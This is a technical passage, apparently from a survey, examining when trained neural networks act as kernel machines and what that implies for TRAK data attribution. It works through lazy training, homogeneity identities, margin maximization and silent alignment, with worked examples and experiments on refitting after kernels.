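Weight decay stops that growth but creates another difficulty. The usual penalty pulls every weight towards zero, and a vector of m standard Gaussian weights has length about √m. Shrinking every weight by 1% moves the vector a distance of 1 for 10,000 weights and 10 for a million. This distance grows with the width, so the weights of a wide enough network move outside the fixed radius within which the curvature bound holds.

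Dividing by square roots is part of the network's *parameterization*, meaning how its formula uses the weights. Most software omits the division and draws smaller initial weights instead. The network can represent the same functions either way, but its gradients have different sizes. According to Liu and colleagues, this change multiplies the kernel and the Hessian by the same factor, so their ratio still favours linearity. But the kernel grows in proportion to the width m, so the learning rate has to fall as 1/m to reproduce the same training.

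### Wide networks whose features move

An infinitely wide network can learn features under a different scaling. Chizat and colleagues show that the factor 1/√m in the one-layer example leads to lazy training as m grows, while replacing it with 1/m leads to the mean-field limit, in which individual units keep moving. The remainder bound explains the difference. The table shows how each quantity grows or shrinks with m when training has to change the output by about 1.

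| Factor in front of the sum | Length of gradient | Curvature | Length of move | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√m | 1 | 1/√m | 1 | 1/√m |
| 1/m | 1/√m | 1/m | √m | 1 |

With the factor 1/m, the curvature falls faster, but the gradient is so small that the weights have to move much further, so the error bound doesn't improve. In a synthetic test, Chizat and colleagues trained wide networks to imitate a network with three hidden units. The test error got worse as the width grew with the factor 1/√m, but stayed close to zero with 1/m.

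*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) extends this contrast to a family of scaling rules, which specify how the weight multipliers, initial variances and learning rate depend on the width. If a rule is stable, meaning that nothing diverges as the width grows, and non-trivial, meaning that training changes the output, then it leads either to feature learning or to training with a fixed kernel, but not both.

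In this theorem, "feature" means the activity of the hidden units, not the gradient. The two behave differently in a case the theorem excludes, a network with one hidden layer, no non-linearity and a fixed output layer. Training changes the activity of its hidden units, but the tangent kernel stays constant because the output is linear in the trained weights. Whether a wide network with ordinary non-linear units is lazy depends on how its designers scale it, not just on how many weights it has.

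### What a lazy network gives TRAK

In the lazy regime, where the initial kernel and the after kernel coincide in the limit, the curvature bound also covers retraining. If the original run and a run on altered data start from the same weights and both end within a distance R of them, the two endpoints are at most 2R apart, and the line between them stays inside the ball of radius R around the starting weights. The surrogate's error at the retrained weights is then at most ½ · M · (2R)² = 2MR², where M is now the largest curvature in the ball. For a fixed R, this bound falls as 1/√m.

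The guarantee is weaker when the second run starts from new random weights. Both runs have nearly the same kernel, but their initial outputs differ at random, and part of that difference remains after lazy training. Averaging the outputs of several networks reduces this noise.

The surrogate can also fail to identify the retrained weights even if it is accurate there. Suppose a lazy network fits all its training examples exactly under squared error. If one example is removed, the old weights still fit the rest exactly, so refitting the surrogate by gradient descent from θ* changes nothing and the estimated influence is zero. Retraining from the initial weights would generally lead to different weights that also fit the remaining examples. Adding a penalty on the distance from the initial weights determines which solution to choose.

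### Leave-one-out influence in wide networks

Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime*, use that penalty. They study networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. They train only the first layer, using gradient flow on squared error plus the penalty. They define influence as the change in the loss on a test example when they remove a training example. They prove that, if the network is wide enough and its initial weights are small enough, this influence is within a chosen tolerance of the influence in kernel regression with the infinite-width kernel. In that kernel regression, a short formula gives the exact effect of removing an example.

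This theorem is about leave-one-out influence itself, but it requires a very wide network. With the tolerance, the penalty and the probability of failure held fixed, its two conditions together make the required width grow as the tenth power of the number of training examples, n, so doubling the training set multiplies the required width by 1,024. The tolerance can't really stay fixed, though, because an error bound of 0.01 is of little use when the influence is 0.001. If influences shrink as 1/n, the tolerance must shrink at least as fast, and the required width then grows at least as fast as the fourteenth power of n.

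In practice, much narrower networks were enough. Zhang and Zhang trained networks to distinguish sevens from nines in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and cars from planes in CIFAR-10, using 5,000 training images for each task. They then retrained the networks, leaving out one image at a time, and compared the results with the kernel's predictions.

| Hidden units | Pearson correlation, MNIST | Spearman correlation, MNIST | Pearson correlation, CIFAR-10 | Spearman correlation, CIFAR-10 |
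|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.977 | 0.934 | 0.968 | 0.858 |
| 80,000 | 0.996 | 0.973 | 0.996 | 0.961 |

The agreement improved with width, as the theorem predicts. However, these networks were chosen to suit the theory, with tiny initial weights, a single trained layer and a penalty for moving away from the starting weights. The results show that the kernel can predict real retraining well when a network is close to lazy, but they are weak evidence about a standard deep image classifier.

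Zhang and Zhang also found that the standard influence estimate for neural networks can be inaccurate even when the linear approximation is good. The estimate multiplies the gradients of the test and training losses by the inverse Hessian of the total training loss. It uses the network's error on a training example after training on it, but the true influence depends on the error the network would make if that example had been left out of training, and this error can be much larger.

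Let λ be the strength of the penalty and λ_min the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix on the training data. Apart from a small correction, the standard estimate misses at least a fraction λ_min/(λ_min + λ) of the influence. This is at least half when λ equals λ_min, and at least about 91% when λ is a tenth of λ_min. The network in this analysis is infinitely wide and exactly linear in its weights, so none of the error comes from linearization. The estimate also tends to be worse for training examples in sparsely populated regions of the data, so the error can change how examples rank by influence as well as the scale of the estimates.

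TRAK's simplified score has the same weakness in principle. It uses the factor 1 − pᵢ, which comes from the model's error on an example it was trained on, and omits the denominator that would correct for this. With squared error, such a correction is exact for a linear model. Random projection limits the effect of omitting it. Each denominator is 1 minus some quantity, and these quantities add up to the number of projected dimensions, so with 2,000 dimensions and 50,000 examples they average only 0.04.

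### Around the final weights of other networks

For a network that has learned features, the remainder bound still holds at θ*, but none of these width theorems gives a value for M there, because their curvature bounds apply around the random initial weights. The bound at θ* depends on the curvature between θ* and the retrained weights and on the distance between them, not on how far the network moved from its initialization.

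The surrogate also has to predict the retrained weights. The curvature of its training loss omits the term Σ ℓ′ᵢ∇²f(xᵢ; θ*), which combines each example's remaining error with the curvature of its output. Suppose a model has one weight θ and is trained on two examples, with half the squared error as the loss. Its output is θ² on the first example, whose target is 0.5, and θ on the second, whose target is 2. Training can converge to θ = 1, where the slopes of the two losses cancel. The curvature there is 6 for the true loss and 5 for the surrogate's. If we retrain with one example counting slightly more or less, the surrogate overestimates the shift in θ by 20%, however small the change.

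The missing term is zero when the model fits every training example exactly, or when its outputs are linear in the weights. It can also cancel across examples, as in the earlier θ² example. Otherwise, the surrogate's relative error does not necessarily shrink when the removed example has less influence. Tong and colleagues analyse the expansion at trained weights directly, for models with fewer weights than examples, and find that the linearization error can be of the same order of magnitude as the influence.

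## Can a network that has learned features still be a kernel machine?

A network that has learned features can still be a kernel machine. Under conditions that many simple architectures can meet, the trained network is exactly a kernel machine that uses its after kernel (the tangent kernel at the final weights), however far that kernel has moved from its initial value. A lazy network is close to a kernel machine because its kernel barely changes during training, but that explanation doesn't apply to a network that has learned features.

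### An exact form from weight decay

A network is *homogeneous* of degree L if multiplying all its weights by a positive number a multiplies its output by a^L. A ReLU network without bias terms has this property, and L is its number of layers, because each layer contributes one factor of a. Differentiating f(x; aθ) = a^L f(x; θ) with respect to a, and then setting a to 1, gives Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions:

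∇f(x; θ) · θ = L · f(x; θ).

Weight decay of strength λ adds (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the training loss. At a stationary point θ* of this penalized loss, the slopes cancel:

Σ ℓ′ᵢ gᵢ + λθ* = 0, so θ* = −(1/λ) Σ ℓ′ᵢ gᵢ.

The final weights are therefore a weighted sum of the training examples' tangent features. Taking the inner product with the tangent features of any input x, and applying Euler's theorem on the left, gives

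f(x; θ*) = −(1/(Lλ)) Σ ℓ′ᵢ K(x, xᵢ),

where K is the after kernel. This is a kernel machine with no offset, and its coefficients do not depend on x. If the loss is half the squared error, then ℓ′ᵢ = f(xᵢ; θ*) − yᵢ, and the formula is the solution of kernel ridge regression with penalty Lλ.

The model f = uvx, with weights u and v, is homogeneous of degree 2. Its tangent features are (vx, ux), so its kernel is (u² + v²)xx′. Suppose we train it on the input 1 with target 1 and the input 2 with target 3, using half the squared error and λ = 0.5. The best weights have u = v and uv = 1.3, so the kernel is 2.6xx′. The outputs on the two training inputs are 1.3 and 2.6, which makes the ℓ′ᵢ equal to 0.3 and −0.4. Since Lλ = 1, the identity gives

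f(x) = −(0.3 × 2.6x) + (0.4 × 5.2x) = 1.3x,

which is the trained model.

The derivation uses only the final weights, so the starting point, the training path and the network's width don't matter. The identity holds even at u = v = 0, a stationary point where the model has learned nothing, because both sides are zero there.

The formula requires a homogeneous network, and bias terms after the first layer and the shortcut connections of residual networks usually break homogeneity. It also requires training to have converged. If the penalized loss still has gradient r at the final weights, the formula differs from the network's output by g(x) · r/(Lλ). For five layers and λ = 0.0005, that is 400 times the inner product of g(x) and r, so a gradient that looks negligible can make the formula inaccurate.

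### Wide networks that learn features

Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, reach the same formula by following the output during training. Under gradient flow with weight decay, the output on x changes at the rate

−Σ ℓ′ᵢ K(x, xᵢ) − Lλ f(x),

with the kernel and losses taken at the current weights. The training examples push the output one way and weight decay shrinks it towards zero. When the two balance, f(x) stops changing and the identity holds.

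This equation also shows why the earlier kernels drop out of the final formula. Weight decay shrinks the effect of each past update exponentially, at rate Lλ, so after enough time only updates made with the settled kernel matter. Without weight decay (λ = 0), the initial function and the early kernels can permanently affect the learned function.

Lauditi and colleagues tested this on a two-layer network with 5,000 hidden units and 300 images from two CIFAR-10 classes. Kernel regression on the final kernel closely matched the network's test outputs when the network was trained with weight decay, but not when it was trained without it. The comparison is small, but it varies weight decay, the factor that should matter according to the derivation.

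The identity holds at finite width too. The infinite-width limit adds a set of equations for the final kernel, which Lauditi and colleagues solve numerically without training a finite network. They use a scaling under which features still change during training as the width grows. They note that in the lazy scaling, training indefinitely with weight decay makes the features and the output collapse to zero. The computation needed to solve the equations grows with the cube of both the number of examples and the number of time steps.

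They call the resulting kernel *adaptive* because it depends on the training data. It gave a lower test loss on two CIFAR-10 classes than the fixed kernels of lazy training, except over a narrow range of small training-set sizes, where feature learning could overfit. They also derive a second adaptive kernel, for training with added noise, that compares inputs by their last-layer activity rather than their tangent features. They write that, for networks in general, there is still no complete theory of when regression on the final tangent kernel reproduces the trained network.

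### Classifiers trained without weight decay

Under the plain logistic loss, the weights of a classifier that can fit every label keep growing, so any exact statement must be about their direction. Lyu and Li (2019) study that direction in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*.

The *margin* of an example is yᵢ f(xᵢ), which is positive when the network classifies it correctly. Longer weights raise every margin of a network that classifies all its examples correctly, so Lyu and Li divide the smallest margin by ‖θ‖^L. They assume a homogeneous network, a loss with an exponential tail such as the logistic loss, and a training loss that at some point falls low enough to guarantee that every training label is right. Their theorem covers gradient flow, and also gradient descent with suitable step sizes if the network is smooth. They prove that a slightly smoothed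 version of the normalized margin never decreases after that point. They also prove that any direction the weights settle into satisfies, after rescaling, the first-order optimality conditions of this problem:

minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every i.

Those conditions, named after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker (KKT), require θ = Σ μᵢ yᵢ gᵢ. Each μᵢ is at least zero, and is exactly zero unless example i's margin equals 1. Euler's theorem then gives

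f(x) = (1/L) Σ μᵢ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ),

which is the weight-decay identity with μᵢ yᵢ in place of −ℓ′ᵢ/λ.

Because the network is non-linear in its weights, the KKT conditions do not guarantee the largest possible margin, even among nearby weights. But with the tangent features fixed at the limiting direction, finding the linear classifier with the widest margin on them is a convex problem, so the same conditions guarantee a global optimum. The network therefore ends up equivalent to a hard-margin support vector machine on its own final features, assigning the same label to every input (for ReLU networks, this needs a suitable choice of gradient at the kinks). Long cites this theory as part of the reason for testing after kernels with a hard-margin support vector machine.

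In practice, training approaches the limit very slowly. Lyu and Li show that the length of the weights grows like (log t)^(1/L). At exactly that rate, the weights of a three-layer network would double in length between time 1,000 and time 10²⁴. When they trained convolutional networks on MNIST at a constant learning rate, the normalized margin was about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data and still rising. A schedule that raised the learning rate as the loss fell brought the margin to about 0.0012 in the same number of passes, with a training loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. If training stops at an ordinary loss, the network may therefore still be some way from the support vector machine the theorem describes.

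The optimizer also matters. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) extends the theorem to steepest descent in other norms, including sign gradient descent, which moves every weight by the same amount. The margin problem then uses the corresponding norm to measure the size of the weights. The kernel formula above relies on the Euclidean norm because the gradient of ½‖θ‖² is θ itself, which makes the weights a sum of tangent features. This step generally fails in other norms.

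### Learning the kernel before the function

Even without weight decay, a network trained on squared error can end up equivalent to kernel regression with its after kernel, if the kernel settles early enough. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, call this *silent alignment*. It occurs when the weights start very small, at scale σ. The initial output is then of order σ^L and the kernel of order σ^(2L−2), so training hardly changes the output at first. But the tangent features are also tiny, so small steps can change their directions completely. The kernel therefore takes on its final shape while the loss is barely decreasing.

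After that, the kernel grows only in overall size. Multiplying the kernel by a constant changes the speed of training but not the solution it reaches, so this phase is equivalent to training with a fixed kernel and a changing learning rate. The result is kernel regression with the final kernel, up to an error of order σ^L.

Atanasov and colleagues work this out for a two-layer network without non-linearities. Let the target be s(β · x), where β is a direction of length 1 and s is the strength of the signal. If the inputs are *whitened*, meaning that they vary equally in every direction, the kernel becomes proportional to

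x · x′ + (β · x)(β · x′).

Similarity along β now counts twice as much as similarity in any other direction, or L times as much in a network with L layers. The kernel aligns in a time of about 1/s, while the loss starts falling at about (1/s) log(s/σ²), where σ is the scale of the initial weights. For s = 1, the loss starts falling at about 9.2 when σ is 0.01 and 18.4 when σ is 0.0001, so making the initial weights a hundred times smaller only doubles the delay. With three or more layers, both times grow at the same rate as σ shrinks, but alignment still came first in the experiments.

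The effect also appeared in non-linear networks. Atanasov and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on 1,000 whitened images of the digits 0 and 1. The kernel had aligned by about time 50, before the loss began to change at about time 300. Regression on the final kernel described the network's test outputs well, while regression on the initial kernel did not. The outputs of a wide residual network trained on 100 whitened CIFAR-10 images also correlated strongly with the final kernel's predictions.

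Silent alignment is weaker when the inputs vary more in some directions than others. The kernel then aligns first with a mixture of the target direction and the high-variance directions, and has to realign while the loss is falling, so the network does some of its early learning with a kernel that differs from the final one. Two-layer linear networks still reach the kernel regression solution, but non-linear ones may not. When Atanasov and colleagues trained a ReLU network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the less they whitened the data, the more the network differed from regression on its final kernel. The final kernel still predicted the network much better than the initial one did. Ordinary image data are far from whitened because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so silent alignment is at best a partial explanation of why an after kernel might match an ordinary image classifier.

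### Averaging the kernel over training

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, makes a much more general claim, with no condition on homogeneity, width, initialization or convergence. Under gradient flow, the output on x changes at the rate −Σ ℓ′ᵢ K(x, xᵢ). Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives the final output exactly. Domingos defines the *path kernel* as the tangent kernel integrated over training, and writes the result as

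f(x) = b(x) + Σ aᵢ · (path kernel between x and xᵢ),

where b is the initial network. The coefficient aᵢ is the average of −ℓ′ᵢ over training, with each moment weighted by the tangent kernel between x and xᵢ.

That weighting is a problem because it makes aᵢ depend on x. Suppose training has two phases of length 1, and −ℓ′ᵢ is 2 in the first and 0.4 in the second.

| Test input | Kernel with xᵢ in each phase | Path kernel | Contribution of xᵢ | Coefficient aᵢ |
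|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, then 3 | 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 3, then 1 | 4 | 6.4 | 1.6 |

The path kernel gives A and B the same similarity to xᵢ, yet xᵢ contributes twice as much to B. In an ordinary kernel machine, the training data determine the coefficients, which are the same for every x, so predictions vary with x only through the kernel. If the coefficients can also vary with x, the form barely restricts the function, because a single training example x₁ can represent any function f wherever K(x, x₁) isn't zero, using the coefficient f(x)/K(x, x₁).

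Domingos acknowledges in a remark that the coefficients depend on x, but argues that they still play a similar role to ordinary example weights. He also offers a version in which every coefficient is −1 and the loss derivative moves inside the integral. The coefficients then no longer depend on x, but the similarity measure depends on the training example's errors and is no longer symmetric between two inputs. Atanasov and colleagues conclude that the construction isn't a kernel method in the traditional sense, and Lauditi and colleagues object for the same reason. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find the varying coefficients hard to interpret and point out that the exact kernel machine is the network's rate of change at each moment.

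Later work has removed some of the theorem's other restrictions. Courtois and colleagues prove a version for finite steps, with an error on the order of the sum of squared step sizes. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) eliminates that error by following the test input's gradient along the straight line between successive weights. It represents the network as a sum of kernel machines, one per training step. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) shows that a changing learning rate only adds a factor inside the integral. None of these results gives the network a single kernel with fixed coefficients.

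Domingos also argues that the theorem casts doubt on the idea that deep networks discover new representations, since they rely on the gradients of a predefined function. This does not follow, because the architecture fixes only the formula for the gradient. The gradient's value depends on the current weights, which depend on the data. A path kernel can therefore include a great deal of feature learning.

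### Why an exact form does not predict retraining

Each term of the homogeneity identity can be read as its example's share of the output. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample Based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, give a formal basis for such explanations by proving that any scores satisfying a certain set of axioms must each be a coefficient for the training example times a kernel between that example and the test input. A further axiom, *efficiency*, requires the scores to add up to the model's output, as the terms of the identity do. However, none of the axioms concerns what a retrained model would do.

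TRAK's simplified score has the same general form as the identity, and the same coefficient up to a constant. When every label is 1, −ℓ′ᵢ equals 1 − pᵢ, the first factor in the score. But the identity uses the plain after kernel, while TRAK's kernel includes an inverse matrix that accounts for how the remaining examples respond when one is removed.

The model f = uvx shows how much this matters. The table gives each training example's influence on the output at x = 1, where the trained model outputs 1.3. The middle columns come from refitting two linear models without that example: kernel ridge regression on the after kernel, and the linearized surrogate with the original weight decay.

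| Example | Term in the identity | Kernel regression | Linearized surrogate | True influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, target 1 | −0.78 | −0.068 | −0.072 | −0.075 |
| Input 2, target 3 | 2.08 | 0.578 | 0.671 | 0.8 |

The term for the first example is ten times its true influence. Both refits come much closer to the true influence, because they also adjust the other example's coefficient.

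Retraining without the second example lowers uv from 1.3 to 0.5 and changes the kernel from 2.6xx′ to xx′. Both refits underestimate the drop in uv because they keep the old kernel. The identity also holds exactly for the retrained model, but with the new kernel, which cannot be derived from the old one.

The refits also differ from each other, although both linear models reproduce the original network exactly before an example is removed. By Euler's theorem, the surrogate's offset for a homogeneous network is −(L − 1)f(x; θ*). The surrogate keeps this offset fixed when an example is removed, while the kernel regression has no offset and a penalty L times as large. An exact match on the original data therefore doesn't determine which linear model to use for attribution.

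The maximum-margin form can similarly fail to predict the effect of retraining without an example. An example with μᵢ = 0 has no effect on the support vector machine, so the fixed kernel predicts zero influence. The old weights still satisfy the KKT conditions after the example is removed, but a network can have many directions that satisfy them, and retraining may follow a different path to a different one. Under silent alignment, removing an example can also change the shape of the kernel. For whitened data, β is the part of the target direction that lies in the span of the training inputs, and deleting an input can shrink that span.

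As in the earlier example of a surrogate with the wrong curvature, the relative error does not vanish when the change in the data is small. If one example in the uvx model counts very slightly more or less, the surrogate underestimates the effect by 3.7%, and the kernel regression underestimates it by 7.1%.

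## How well does the final kernel reproduce a network trained from scratch?

Most image classifiers violate at least one of the conditions under which a trained network is exactly a kernel machine. They have bias terms or shortcut connections, stop training before fully converging, or learn from images that are far from whitened. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how closely the after kernel reproduces such a network.

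### How far the kernel moves during training

Fort and colleagues compare the kernels at two settings of the weights by computing the kernel entries for every pair of images in a fixed set at each setting. They treat each table of entries as a vector and define the *kernel distance* as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Multiplying a kernel by a constant doesn't change the distance, so the measure ignores growth in overall size. Suppose the kernel entry for each of two images with itself is 1 and the entry for the two images together is 0, and training changes these values to 2 and 1. The cosine is then 4/√20, or 0.894, and the kernel distance is 0.106.

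Fort and colleagues tracked this distance in ResNet20, a 20-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar 100-class dataset. The kernel changed quickly in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and more slowly afterwards. Standard training lowers the learning rate partway through, which could by itself slow the kernel's change, so they repeated the CIFAR-10 run at a constant learning rate. The kernel still changed fastest at the start, then continued to change at a roughly constant speed. A wider residual network and a small convolutional network behaved similarly.

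To study what kind of features training produces, Long swapped the top-left and bottom-right quarters of images and measured the cosine similarity between the tangent features of the original and altered images. The swap scrambles the overall layout but leaves most local detail intact. In convolutional networks modelled on VGG, a standard image architecture, the similarity fell during training, so the features came to depend more on the layout of the whole image. In fully connected networks, it rose sharply in the first epoch and then declined, but stayed above its initial value. Small shifts, rotations and zooms gave a similar pattern in most cases, with similarity jumping after one epoch and then slowly declining. The features were therefore still changing long after the first few epochs.

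How much the kernel changes during training depends on how the network is scaled. In *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019) trained fully connected networks to sort pictures of clothes into two groups. They subtracted each network's initial output, multiplied the result by a factor α, and varied α over eleven orders of magnitude. For hidden layers of width h, networks switched between feature learning and lazy training at an α of order 1/√h. Below this boundary, the kernel's change scaled as (√h · α)^(−a), where a is less than 2 and approaches 2 in deeper networks. Dividing α by ten therefore multiplied the change by 10^a, which approaches 100 as depth grows.

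A bigger change did not always improve accuracy. Fully connected networks generally had lower test error when training was lazy, while convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 did better when they learned features. The large drops in accuracy that Chizat and colleagues measured for lazy image classifiers were in convolutional networks, so they do not apply to every network.

### Linearizing at different times

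On standard image benchmarks, a network usually does much better than its linearization around the initial weights. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, call this gap the *non-linear advantage* and note that it is much smaller for linearizations around weights from later in training.

Fort and colleagues measured how test error depends on when a network is linearized. They trained ResNet20 to a chosen epoch, then switched to its linearization and trained that for up to 200 more epochs. Linearizing after three or four epochs cut the test error to at most a third of what they got by linearizing at the start. Linearizing after 30 to 90 epochs gave essentially the same error as training the network itself for all 200 epochs. Adding the second-order Taylor term lowered the error further, but the error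 still fell in the same way as they expanded around later epochs.

Some of this agreement follows from the set-up. The expansion includes the network's own outputs at the expansion point, so the linear model starts out exactly as accurate as the network, and it has less left to learn when the expansion point comes later in training. Fort and colleagues also stopped training the linear model when its test error was lowest.

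They also trained the linear model with a learning rate of 0.001, a hundredth of the rate they used for the network, and a smaller learning rate can lower the error by itself. As a control, they continued training the ordinary network from the same weights at the smaller rate. The network did better than the linear model only if they switched to the smaller rate within the first few epochs. After that, the two models reached about the same test error. This is better evidence than the match with the fully trained network, because both models started from the same weights and used the same learning rate.

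Linearized models can also be more accurate than the networks themselves. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues kept the CIFAR-10 images but replaced their labels, using the sign of a different eigenfunction of the network's initial kernel for each task. Both the networks and their linearizations around the initial weights were less accurate on tasks with smaller eigenvalues, but the linearizations were much more accurate than the networks. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues attribute the networks' poor results mainly to the change in their kernels, which made the networks overfit.

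In a second set of tasks, the label depended on which side of a flat boundary an input fell. Convolutional networks were clearly more accurate than their linearizations on these tasks, even though Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues had derived the boundaries from the kernel. The gap in accuracy between a network and its initial linearization therefore depends heavily on the labels, and either model can be more accurate.

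### Moving away from the expansion point

A linear model can reach a low test error even when it no longer resembles the network. Fort and colleagues linearized a WideResNet, a wider residual network, partway through training, trained the linear model, and copied the resulting weights back into the network. Linearizing later improved the linear model's test error but did not improve the network's accuracy with the copied weights. Training had moved the linear model's weights outside the region where the expansion was accurate.

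This is a failure of local accuracy, which we couldn't detect by comparing test errors alone. It matters for TRAK because TRAK's surrogate also predicts the network's output at weights other than the final ones. Removing one training example may change the weights much less than 200 epochs of training does, so the failure is a reason for caution especially when the weights change a lot.

In another experiment, Fort and colleagues made two copies of a partly trained network and trained them on the same data with different random batches. Copies made very early in training ended up in separate *basins*, or regions of low loss, and the error rose sharply along the straight line between their weights. Copies made after the first few epochs ended up in the same basin, without that rise in error. Copies in different basins also disagreed on more test images than copies in the same basin.

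Fort and colleagues then measured the true test error across the plane through the weights of the original network and its two copies. They compared it with the error predicted by a first-order expansion around either the original network or one of the copies. The prediction was roughly right when the copies shared a basin, but failed when they did not.

Researchers usually check a data attribution method by retraining the network from new random weights, which resembles the case of different basins. The expansion around the first network's final weights may then be a poor guide to the weights that the second run reaches. A surrogate could still work if reordering the second network's units, which leaves its outputs unchanged, brings its weights closer to the first network's, or if the method only has to predict outputs averaged over many runs. The comparison of test errors does not address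 either possibility.

### Refitting the final kernel

The most common experiment measures refit accuracy, which doesn't require moving the weights. Long did this for three two-class problems: telling 3 from 8 and 5 from 6 in MNIST, and cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. The two main networks had about 100,000 weights each. One was a VGG-like convolutional network, and the other was a fully connected network with four hidden layers of 94 units. Long trained them for up to 200 epochs, fitted a hard-margin support vector machine using the kernel from several points in training, and averaged the results over ten runs.

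For fully connected networks on the digits and the VGG-like network on cats and dogs, the kernel after a few epochs gave a much lower test error than the initial kernel. For the VGG-like network on the digits, the initial kernel was already quite good, so it had less room to improve. The support vector machine often had a much lower test error than the network that supplied its kernel, and the network took much of training to catch up. Long's informal interpretation is that training determines most of the features early, and that much of the remaining training fits a linear model to them.

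The late agreement is consistent with the maximum-margin theory, but Long also found a case that contradicts the theory. In an experiment on learning rates, a network trained to distinguish 3 from 8 reached almost zero training error, yet the support vector machine on its after kernel had a lower test error than the network. Long concludes that this network was not approximating the maximum-margin classifier on its features.

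In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10. They chose this dataset because it was large enough to measure how the test error falls as the training set grows. They refitted each after kernel twice, once on the images the network had been trained on and once on an equal number of new images. The error was close to the network's both times, so the kernel's success did not depend on reusing the same images.

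The paper summarizes each learning curve by an exponent β, meaning that the error shrinks roughly as n^(−β) for n training examples. The last column here uses each exponent to calculate how much the training data would have to grow to halve the error if the curve followed this rule exactly.

| Model | Exponent β | Growth in data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | 9.6 times |
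| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 26 times |
| Initial kernel | 0.185 | 42 times |
| After kernel from 16,000 images, refitted | 0.103 | 840 times |
| After kernel from 64,000 images, refitted | 0.097 | 1,270 times |

The after kernel from 64,000 images was more accurate than the one from 16,000, even though its exponent was slightly smaller, so a low exponent doesn't mean a high error. The exponents are low because each kernel stays fixed, while a network's features improve with more data. Vyas and colleagues always refitted on just 500 images, but the results kept improving as they learned the kernel from more images, going from 500 to about a million.

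Wei and colleagues report refits on much larger networks, but they computed their kernels before any training on the target task. The table shows test errors for networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The last column gives the share of the gap between last-layer regression and fine-tuning that the tangent kernel closed.

| Network | Data | Last-layer regression | Tangent-kernel regression | Fine-tuning | Share of gap closed |
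|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 14.0% | 6.7% | 4.3% | 75% |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 33.9% | 19.0% | 15.9% | 83% |
| ResNet-50 | Flowers-102 | 9.7% | 7.0% | 5.6% | 66% |
| ResNet-101 | Food-101 | 33.7% | 21.3% | 15.3% | 67% |

The pretrained gradients were much better features than the last layer alone, though none of these kernels is an after kernel.

### Does the kernel settle early?

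Fort and colleagues describe a short period of rapid change followed by a slower one, as does Long. Vyas and colleagues dispute that these are two distinct phases. They trained their convolutional network on 64,000 images for 32 epochs, which brought its training error below 5%. During training, they repeatedly extracted the kernel and refitted it on the whole training set.

For about the first 140 batches, or half an epoch, the kernel's test error hardly changed, and the network behaved much like its initial linearization. After that, the error fell along a roughly straight line on a log-log plot of error against time, where Vyas and colleagues saw no later slowdown. They found similar behaviour on photographs of house numbers.

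A straight line on such a graph can look like a sudden slowdown on ordinary axes. Suppose a kernel's test error is 8% after one epoch, 4% after ten and 2% after a hundred. Each tenfold increase in training time halves the error, so the logarithmic graph shows a straight line. On ordinary axes, the error falls by an average of 0.44 percentage points per epoch until epoch 10, then by only 0.022 points per epoch until epoch 100.

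Vyas and colleagues say that their results are compatible with those of Fort and colleagues, and attribute the difference to the axes. Their shorter training run can't explain it, because it lasted 32 epochs and the rapid phase that Fort and colleagues describe ends within two or three. The datasets and one of the measurements do differ. Kernel distance measures how much the similarities between images change, while refit error measures how useful those similarities are for the task, so a slow change in the similarities could still steadily reduce refit error.

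In both accounts, the kernel keeps changing after the first few epochs. Vyas and colleagues expect it to settle as the training loss approaches zero. A kernel from partway through training therefore differs from the after kernel but may still be a good substitute for it, which fits the modest drop in score that Park and colleagues saw when they applied TRAK to partly trained networks.

Long trained networks at different learning rates until each reached the same low training loss, and found that higher rates generally produced final kernels with lower refit error. Vyas and colleagues found that the learning rate also affects the networks themselves. Tripling their usual rate raised the network's exponent from 0.307 to 0.333, and dividing it by ten lowered the exponent to 0.262. Dividing it by a thousand gave 0.204, between the exponents of the initial kernel and the infinite-width kernel.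 Small learning rates thus removed much of the network's advantage over fixed kernels in this case, though Vyas and colleagues say more evidence is needed on training in the limit of very small steps.

### Comparing the outputs image by image

The refits so far have been compared with networks by error rate. Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, instead ask whether a kernel model gives the same outputs as the network on individual inputs. They object to using test accuracy for this because two models can have the same accuracy while getting different inputs right.

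Their surrogate gives each class a score,

(score for class c) = Σ w_c,i · K(x, xᵢ) + b_c,

and converts the scores to probabilities in the same way as the network. They fit the coefficients w_c,i and the bias b_c to the network's training data, using the usual classification loss. The surrogate contains none of the network's own outputs, unlike TRAK's, so agreement with the network isn't automatic.

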